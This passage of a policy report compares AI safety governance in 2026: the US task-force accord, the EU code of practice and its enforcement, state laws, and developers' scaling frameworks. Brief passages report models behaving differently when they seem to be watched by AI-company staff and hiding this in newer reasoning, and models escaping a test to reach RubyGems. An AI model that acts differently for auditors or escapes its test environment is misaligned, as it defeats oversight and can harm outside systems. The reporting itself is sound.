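The roadmaps should cover cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). The companies must also publish a process for stopping models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that these controls will monitor "critical areas" that nobody has defined. Faisal also reports that the White House said the companies "will aim" to meet all the measures, whereas in Stan's list "aim" applies only to the board meeting. If Faisal is right, a company could miss every date and still say it had aimed to meet them.

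Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), judged that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". It does, because companies now have deadlines they can miss. The earlier pledges also give some reason to expect compliance. Companies mostly kept those that called for a single, visible action, and announcing a roadmap and hiring an auditor are both actions of that kind.

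Meeting the deadlines may not require much, however. A company could meet them all before anyone had audited a model by signing a contract with an auditor on 30 December, publishing a short roadmap the next day, writing its own minimum standards in January and holding one board committee meeting. The order of the dates is also odd, because the deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for the standards that the audit might use. An auditor could help to write those standards, but would then be judging its own work.

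From now on the task force and the companies will communicate through the industry's Frontier Model Forum. This should make it easier to agree on common standards, but officials will also hear more from the industry as a group and perhaps less from a single company that wants stricter rules. The forum's members also differ from the accord's signatories. At the end of 2024 the forum included Microsoft and Amazon, which have not signed the accord, but not the signatories Nvidia and xAI.

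The White House and the companies also jointly said on 3 December that recent advances in AI posed no immediate, widespread threat to encryption. They may well be right, but it is awkward for a body that oversees companies to join them in reassuring the public.

### An audit without a standard

Unlike financial auditors, AI auditors have no detailed rules about what to examine or what counts as a failure, as Krywko reports, and their methods are developing more slowly than the models. Two auditors could examine different things at the same company and reach opposite conclusions, and both would satisfy the accord.

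Amodei's September essay had gone further, proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams. The evaluators could publish their findings. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. The accord that Amodei signed 17 days later includes an outside auditor, but not that level of access or the right to publish.

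Even Amodei's version drew criticism from people who know auditing. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that even a million documents don't help auditors, who mainly need to talk to people. But auditors who share an office with those people may become their friends and go easy on them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". She also expects companies to decide what to redact for political and commercial reasons.

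These objections conflict, because more access to staff makes an auditor better informed but possibly less independent. A right to publish would help with both problems, since other experts could then check whether an auditor had been too friendly. Without that right, the public will have to trust the company's account of whether its auditor was satisfied, and the company may not give one.

A model might also mislead an auditor by behaving better for the auditor than for a customer. In August the nonprofit laboratory Transluce gave frontier models identical tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The models' behaviour varied with the user, and they gave more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at AI companies, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones do not, so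 an auditor would find the change in behaviour harder to notice.

### Is self-policing enough?

Supporters mostly defend the accord as a first step. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute considers it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves questions unanswered (Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it "a start", but may have meant different things. Amodei added that AI had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion". David Sacks, by contrast, treated the matter as largely settled, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

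Trump defended leaving the work to the companies by telling reporters that it is "very hard" for outsiders to get into the models because "they're very complex". He has a point, since even government testers depend on developers' help. But the British and American institutes found flaws that OpenAI and Anthropic had missed, so the models' complexity is a better reason to give outsiders more access than to do without them.

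Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balances regulation with room for innovation, including innovation in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Jia pointed to the summer's hacks and expects such failures to do more damage as models improve.

The companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before. Like the 2023 commitments, the accord does not record what each company was doing before it signed, so it is hard to tell how much the accord adds. The auditor and the board committee seem most likely to be new. The accord also omits some of the 2023 commitments, such as public reports on new models.

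The accord contains no written penalty, but companies still have some reason to comply. Every developer has known since June that a letter from the Commerce Department can take a model off the market, and a company that ignored the task force might expect one. Trump made that threat less believable by promising, on the day of the signing, not to hold the technology back. Companies also have little way to know which promises they must keep when the penalty depends on the president's mood.

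Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, thinks the accord does not address the cause of the problem. Pascal argues that developers are in a race that leads them to make unsafe decisions while the public bears the consequences, and that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself will reduce the harm. The accord does make six rivals accept similar audits, so none of them gains much by skipping one. But it does not limit how fast they can develop models, and when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra the day before the signing, it had no assurance that the others would wait.

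## How does bargaining change when a law stands behind the commitments?

Meta's chief executive proposed the September accord, but Meta had refused to sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in 2025. Microsoft and Amazon signed the code but not the accord. A company that does not sign the accord has no duties under it, but one that does not sign the code must still obey the EU's AI Act. In Brussels, developers therefore bargained over what their legal duties would mean in practice, rather than over whether to accept any duties, as they had in Washington.

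### What a company gains by signing the code

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act calls models with "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. It does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much.

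The code fills in those details in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that shows compliance some other way may face closer scrutiny from regulators, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The main benefit of signing is therefore that a company knows in advance what kind of evidence the regulator expects.

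The Act also gave companies a reason not to stall, because the European Commission could write common rules itself if the code was late or inadequate. The Act had already passed, whereas the threat behind most voluntary arrangements is a law that may never pass. Companies still had to guess how strictly the Commission would apply it.

### Who wrote it, and who had access to the writers

Independent experts wrote the code between September 2024 and July 2025, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among the chairs for safety. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reports 13 experts and more than 1,000 contributing stakeholders. The stakeholders included developers, academics, rights holders and campaign groups. The AI Office coordinated the work, and EU member states followed it through a board of their representatives. Drafts appeared in November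 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final text was due in May but came out on 10 July, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union Publishes Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), about three weeks before the duties took effect.

This gave developers less control over the text than they had in the United States in July 2026, when three of them edited a secret draft together. Anyone could read and compare the European drafts. But developers also met the chairs in their own workshops, which most other participants did not attend. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, and LobbyControl argued that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*).

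Companies' access seems to have increased towards the end of the drafting. In a June opinion article, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) complained that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting was closing. By then, the US government had also written to the Commission to oppose the code. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, describes campaigners' plan to complain to the EU's ombudsman about alleged conflicts of interest at the consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting.

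Some special access for developers was hard to avoid, because they know which tests they can run and how long the tests take. A chair who never spoke to them might have written rules that nobody could follow. This is a good argument for open technical workshops, but a weaker one for private meetings in the last weeks, when other participants could no longer respond to the companies.

### What changed between the drafts

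Companies objected most strongly to the second draft. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the draft "regulatory overreach". A paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". Two of the disputes that followed were over which risks companies had to assess and whether outsiders had to test their models.

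Early drafts of the code required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The third draft moved it to a list of risks that companies only had to consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act objected that the change made the protection of fundamental rights optional. The final code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It partly meets the critics' objection by also requiring signatories to look for other serious risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but each company judges for itself whether it has found any.

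The third draft of the code called for independent assessment of a model's systemic risks before release, including model evaluations. The final text requires only the independent evaluations. A company may skip outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and could not find anyone qualified. The second exception could matter a great deal in a field with few evaluators. Still, the code makes outside evaluation the default, unlike the Seoul commitments.

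Both changes went in the direction industry wanted, but it is harder to show that industry caused them. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) describes a "more streamlined structure", and experts might have shortened a long draft without any lobbying. I suspect that lobbying and ordinary editing both played a part, since the chairs needed a text that companies would sign.

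The final rules on reporting incidents set specific deadlines. A signatory has two days to send the AI Office a first report if its model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to people's health, their rights, property or the environment. The September accord has no such deadlines.

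The code gives the AI Office much more information than it gives the public. Signatories must send the office a report on each covered model and on how they manage its risks, but they must publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. In the White House commitments of 2023, companies promised public reports, and the government gained no particular right to see more. The code in effect shifts the main check on companies from the public to a regulator, which is an improvement only if the regulator has the time and skill to read the reports.

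### Meta's refusal and xAI's partial signature

A day after the code of practice came out, Meta, Google and OpenAI had not decided whether to sign it, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players*. OpenAI and Google later signed, as did Anthropic, Mistral, Amazon and Microsoft.

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", that the code created legal uncertainty for developers, and that parts of it went far beyond the AI Act. The last objection has some force, because the Act doesn't mention a five-day deadline or a search for outside evaluators, and a company could reasonably think it can manage risk without either. But the Act still applies to Meta, which has to explain its own method to the AI Office instead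 of relying on a text that the office has already accepted.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on copyright and transparency. xAI said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright rules an "overreach".

xAI's choice suggests that the safety chapter was not the most expensive part of the code. Most of the big signatories had already promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, and the chapter builds on that promise. Copyright rules affect the data that a company can train on, so they may cost it more than another round of testing. Safety campaigners and developers could both accept a chapter that turned existing practice into a documented duty, though for the same reason it may have changed less than its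 length implies.

### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Companies had pressed for a longer delay, and the Commission declined, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. A later amendment, the AI omnibus, postponed other parts of the Act, but the enforcement date for general-purpose models did not change. According to an August 2026 report, rules for stand-alone high-risk systems would now apply from December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products from August 2028. General-purpose models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

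The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The Act leaves room for bargaining even at this stage. Before ordering a company to act, the Commission can hold a "structured dialogue" with it. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. The result would somewhat resemble Anthropic's deal with the Commerce Department in June 2026, but in Europe a statute sets out the steps in advance, and a company can challenge the Commission's decisions in court.

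The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Some developers of the most advanced models had to describe how they protect those models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that some companies received no safety questions because officials were already in close contact with them (*EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). So even with a law in force, cooperation still earned a company lighter treatment.

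That approach became harder to maintain after the summer's hacking incidents. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. In October, Virkkunen disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the two companies had volunteered documents, but officials judged them insufficient.

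In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal cases against both companies could open within weeks, though the decision might slip to January (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. After four months, the office had asked many questions, but there was no report of a fine or a recall.

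Signing the code has not protected either company from investigation. OpenAI also seems to have missed a duty that the code spells out. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission admitted OpenAI did not file a required report on an incident in May, when its models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to report such incidents, which is hard to reconcile with the code it had signed.

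### Can the Act reach a model in testing?

The incidents exposed a legal problem that the drafters of the code could not solve, because it comes from the Act. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but this exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", a phrase meant for planned trials. An agent that escapes a laboratory and attacks a real company fits neither description well.

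The Commission told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replies that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product goes on the market, and that there is no clear consensus on how the office's powers apply before then. I find the Commission's reading more sensible as policy, since a model can do damage before anyone sells it, but a court may give more weight to the Act's wording.

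Even a clear power to restrict a model might not suit the problem, because a company can say it has shut down that model and moved to another, as Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin points out. Pandit suggests checking whether signatories did what the code requires after an incident, such as reassessing the risk and adding safeguards. The voluntary code may be more useful to the regulator here than the Act, because it describes conduct inside the company that the Act mentions only in general terms.

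Resources are a further limit. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act in the European Parliament, thinks the office's powers are adequate but says it needs more political backing, money and expertise to use them. Companies that expect a slow and overworked regulator will give up less in a dialogue with it, whatever the maximum fine.

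### California turns frameworks into duties

California enacted SB 53 after a tougher bill failed. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers responsible for preventing catastrophic harm and required them to be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, then wrote SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure. An early version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

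In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to have California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU code or a testing agreement with CAISI. If the state had agreed, a company could have satisfied a law by joining a voluntary arrangement whose terms the public might never see. The final law includes a much narrower version of the idea, which lets the state accept incident reports made under equivalent federal rules.

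SB 53's main requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must comply with it. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework.

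SB 53's requirement that companies follow their own frameworks can make the promises they made in Seoul legally enforceable. Suppose a company's framework says that it will not release a model until an outside team has spent four weeks attacking its safeguards. If the company releases the model after two weeks of testing, it has broken its Seoul pledge and may also owe California a penalty under SB 53. The state does not have to decide how long testing should last, because it can hold the company to the period in the company's own framework.

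SB 53 makes a developer's safety framework enforceable, but the developer can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that worries about lawsuits also has a reason to write "we will normally seek external testing" instead of committing to a specific period, such as four weeks. Making promises enforceable may therefore make new ones vaguer, and the law sets no minimum level of safety for frameworks.

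An early dispute was about this kind of wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework seemed to require for models with high cyber ability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that combined such ability with long-range autonomy, and that it was confident it had complied. The accusation would have mattered less a year earlier, when no official could have acted on it, but OpenAI could still defend itself by interpreting a sentence it had written.

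### New York drops its limit on releases

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version went further than SB 53 by prohibiting a developer from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could have ruled that a model was too dangerous even if the company's own framework allowed its release. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

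Technology companies and investors lobbied against the bill, and Governor Kathy Hochul pressed for language close to California's. She signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended law has no prohibition on unreasonably risky releases. It cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and, like SB 53, centres on the developer's published framework. Supporters kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than California's, and gained a new oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

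New York offers unusually clear evidence of what industry pressure can do, because the text from before and after the bargaining is public. The companies accepted reporting, which burdens them little, and got rid of the clause that would have let someone outside the companies decide that a model was not safe enough.

### How the legal texts compare with the voluntary ones

| Text | Who sets the danger threshold? | Outside check | Largest penalty |
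|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Nobody | External red-teaming | None |
| September accord, 2026 | The company | An auditor the company chooses | None in the text |
| EU code | The company, but the AI Office can object | Outside evaluators, with exceptions, and the AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |
| SB 53 | The company | None required | $1 million per violation |
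| RAISE Act, as amended | The company | None required | $1 million, then $3 million |

The legal texts are much more specific about procedure. The September accord does not define the powers of a company's internal safety team, while the code devotes a commitment to the subject. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing, owning and monitoring risk and for providing assurance, and must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses how companies should interpret this commitment and adds a checklist. An official who suspects that a safety team is powerless can therefore ask who holds each role and how much computing power the team received.

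The laws differ much more in their penalties than in their procedures. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that SB 53's main duties cover. For the largest developers it is a negligible share, so the state laws rely on publicity and on the risk that a violation will help someone suing the company. The European maximum fine is large enough to affect release decisions if companies believe the Commission will impose it.

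No text in the table requires a public body to set the level of danger at which a company must stop. The original RAISE Act came closest, by letting a court apply a general standard of reasonableness. The AI Office can argue that a company's threshold is too high and order it to reduce a risk, but it starts from the threshold the company chose. Companies have made concessions on disclosure, deadlines and outside testing in both Europe and the United States, but almost everywhere they still decide what level of danger would require them to stop.

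### The struggle over federal pre-emption

State laws also give companies a reason to want a federal law that would pre-empt, or override, state laws on the same subject. A developer that faces different rules in California, New York and perhaps a dozen other states may accept national duties if the federal law removes the state rules.

Congress has so far refused to remove the state laws without replacing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

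The bargaining resumed on 4 June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

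On 23 July, Obernolte and Scott Franklin, another Republican, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. It focuses on the largest developers and most advanced models, and would require those developers to publish risk-management frameworks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill's standards as uniform nationwide, to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

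The FRONTIER Act would bring back the independent audits that California's legislators had dropped, so developers would face a stricter audit rule than either state imposes. In return, they could expect a single regulator and no more unexpected state rules. Whether this exchange is good for safety depends on how the auditors work and whether the federal standard can be raised later, because the states would lose much of their power to set stricter rules themselves.

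A Senate bill would enforce the duties with larger penalties. Democratic Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department on 24 September. Companies would risk penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. A violation that lasted a year could cost about $91 million, far more than under either state law.

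Neither bill was close to passing when Speaker Johnson called consensus "elusive" at the end of September. Both will lapse if they haven't passed by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after New York's law takes effect.

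## Who decides what counts as safe enough?

Judging whether a model is safe enough involves six separate decisions: which risks to consider, how to test for them, what level of ability is too dangerous, what conditions to test under, what the results mean, and what to do next. Developers take part in all of them. Governments have most influence over the tests, and the US government also controls what triggers its own pre-release review.

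### Who makes each decision

In the table below, the government institutes are CAISI and UK AISI, and the column on security agencies mainly describes the NSA's role under Executive Order 14409.

| Decision | Developers | Government institutes | Security agencies | Outside evaluators | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which risks count | List them in their frameworks | Choose subjects for their own tests | Cyber abilities, in the US review | Can argue for others | Encourages common definitions |
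| The test | Build their own | Build their own | Use a classified benchmark | Build their own | Publishes guidance |
| The threshold | Set it in their frameworks | No power to set one | The NSA director sets one for the review | Can criticise it | No power to set one |
| Test conditions | Control access to the model | Negotiate access | Negotiate access | Negotiate access | No direct role |
| The result | Judge it against their frameworks | Report findings to the developer | Decide which models the review covers | Publish opinions | No direct role |
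| The response | Choose safeguards and a release date | Suggest fixes | Receive early access, with other agencies | Suggest changes | No power to require one |

The Commerce Department has no regular role in this scheme, but in June 2026 it overrode Anthropic's decision that Fable 5 was safe enough to sell by issuing an export-control order.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, days after the first White House commitments, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum influences the shared methods and vocabulary that companies bring to governments, but it cannot make a member delay a model. That influence will probably grow now that the White House task force communicates with the industry through the forum.

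A single company can make nearly all six decisions about its own work. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug-bounty programme combined by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes how the company then built an automated system, compared it with bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October. The goal was demanding, and readers can see what Anthropic said it would do because it published the goal in advance, but Anthropic also chose the goal, designed the comparison and judged the result.

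### What the frameworks require for biological weapons

The three best-known frameworks all include thresholds for biological weapons. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. The comparison below uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
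|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | The model helps groups with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Response | Filters, controls on trusted users, continual attack testing, and security against theft | Adequate safeguards before release, and stronger security | Safeguards and a written safety argument before release, and stronger security |
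| Higher threshold | The model can replace one of the few experts able to design a new weapon | The model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes one without human help | No separate level |
| Response | At least the same protections, covering more uses | Stop further development until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards | No separate response |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |

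The lower thresholds sound similar, but each depends on a word that the company interprets. Suppose a developer asks two groups of biology students to plan laboratory steps. Students with only the internet get 25% of the steps right, and students who also have the model get 40%. The developer has to decide whether that is "significant" or "meaningful" help. None of the three frameworks gives a figure, so two honest companies could respond differently to the same result.

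How safe a model looks also depends on what it is compared with. If evaluators compare a new model with everything already on the market, it may seem to add little risk, because a rival's model can already do much the same. Each release would then make the next one look safer. Anthropic avoids this for its higher threshold by suggesting a comparison with the best AI models of 2023, and OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021.

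For the higher threshold, Anthropic commits to less than it describes as adequate protection, and it is open about the difference. It recommends that all developers show that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to get round their safeguards reliably or steal the model. That would probably require "SL4", a security level that the research organisation RAND designed to resist most operations by the leading state hackers. Anthropic itself promises only protections at least as strong as those for the lower threshold.

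### How the frameworks have changed

Companies give reasons when they revise their frameworks, and some of the reasons are more convincing than others.

| Date | Change | Effect | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic replaces fixed tests with a written case that a model is far from its thresholds, and allows longer gaps between full assessments | Looser | Experience with testing |
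| March 2025 | Anthropic adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Tighter | New analysis of the risk |
| April 2025 | OpenAI says it may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones | Looser | Competition |
| May 2025 | Anthropic stops requiring protection against sophisticated insiders at its ASL-3 security level | Looser | Analysis of the risk, perhaps with pressure to meet the standard |
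| September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds a threshold for harmful manipulation | Tighter | New research |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its commitment to pause regardless of what rivals do | Looser | Competition and the lack of regulation |
| April 2026 | Anthropic gives its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews | Tighter | No clear outside cause |
| July 2026 | Anthropic narrows its threshold for automated research | Looser, or clearer | Difficulty defining the threshold |

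When Anthropic revised its safety commitments in October 2024, it said that testing every three months had led its staff to run frequent tests at the expense of better ones. That is believable, because rules written before anyone has tried them often set the wrong schedule. The revision also removed some duties, such as protecting less capable models against distillation, in which someone trains a copy on a model's answers.

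The change of May 2025 is harder to assess. Anthropic argued that biological misuse was more likely to come from many people using a jailbreak than from an employee stealing a model. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic narrowed the requirement only eight days before it had to meet it, when it released Claude Opus 4 under the same security standard.

The July 2026 revision concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's threshold requires overall progress to double, and the company now specifies that AI keeping progress steady does not count. If progress would have fallen from 10 points a year to 5 without AI, and AI keeps it at 10, the threshold is not crossed, even though progress is twice as fast as it would have been. Anthropic says it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and the definition fits that aim. Still, when a company rewrites a definition as its models approach the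 threshold, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the company has clarified the threshold or moved it.

### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI attached conditions to its April 2025 clause. Before adjusting its safeguards, it would confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had written that its adoption of its framework might depend on whether other companies adopted similar measures.

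Anthropic's February 2026 revision went furthest. The company had called its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate protections. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original version, under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training" if its safety work fell behind. The new policy replaces that promise with three conditional ones.

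Anthropic defines a "highly capable" model as one that crosses its threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has a clear lead in developing such a model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level have strong protections, it will delay until its own protections match theirs. If one competitor has a better protection that costs about the same or less to copy, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

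The policy therefore contains no promise to delay when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is the situation Anthropic says prompted the change. Anthropic argues that if careful companies stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is the logic of the race games described earlier, in which a company that acts safely alone falls behind. But rivals can make the same argument, and if every company waits for the others to stop, none of them will.

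Firstpost reported that Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Government pressure is a less likely cause, although the policy came out on the day the Pentagon gave Anthropic its three-day ultimatum over military use. The person who led the rewrite wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that they had been pushing for it for about a year, starting long before that dispute.

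Anthropic's critics and defenders disagree about how much it gave up. The lead author points out that earlier versions always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving a stronger impression. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, a critic replied that Anthropic could have stated the condition directly, and called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". The critic has the better case on how people would have read the policy, because a policy with an exception that depends on competitors is very different from one organised around them.

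Anthropic's talks with the US government have had little visible effect on its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic issued the July version a week after Fable 5 came back online, but none of the five changes listed in it concerns the company's June promises to report jailbreaks and share models earlier. Anthropic also addresses the requirements of California's SB 53 in a separate compliance document, so breaking a promise in the policy would not necessarily break the law.

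Anthropic still held models back after the pause commitment ended. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Under its current policy, the company would "strongly consider" pausing even when none of the policy's conditions applies. Such a pause protects people while it lasts, but Anthropic decides when it starts and ends.

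### When an outside evaluator disagrees

Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by the evaluator METR, covers the February 2026 report and concludes that Anthropic did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. METR criticized the argument but did not find that the models were dangerous.

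The later review is more informative about who sets the standard. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR reached this view after seeing a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data, so an outsider with enough access can examine a developer's judgement in detail.

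METR could not impose its view, however, because Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic must get a full outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automated research and the public report leaves out important information. Anthropic therefore largely decides when an outsider has to check its judgement. It could also remove non-public information from METR's review, although METR could disclose the removal.

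### The argument over perplexity

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to argue in public over how to measure a limit that both might accept. OpenAI proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a huge body of writing to predict the next fragment of text, called a token. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards it for solving problems and behaving as intended. Perplexity measures the model after pretraining only.

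Suppose a test passage has three tokens, and the model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and inverting it gives a perplexity of 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 1.39 for the weaker model and 0.69 for the better one.

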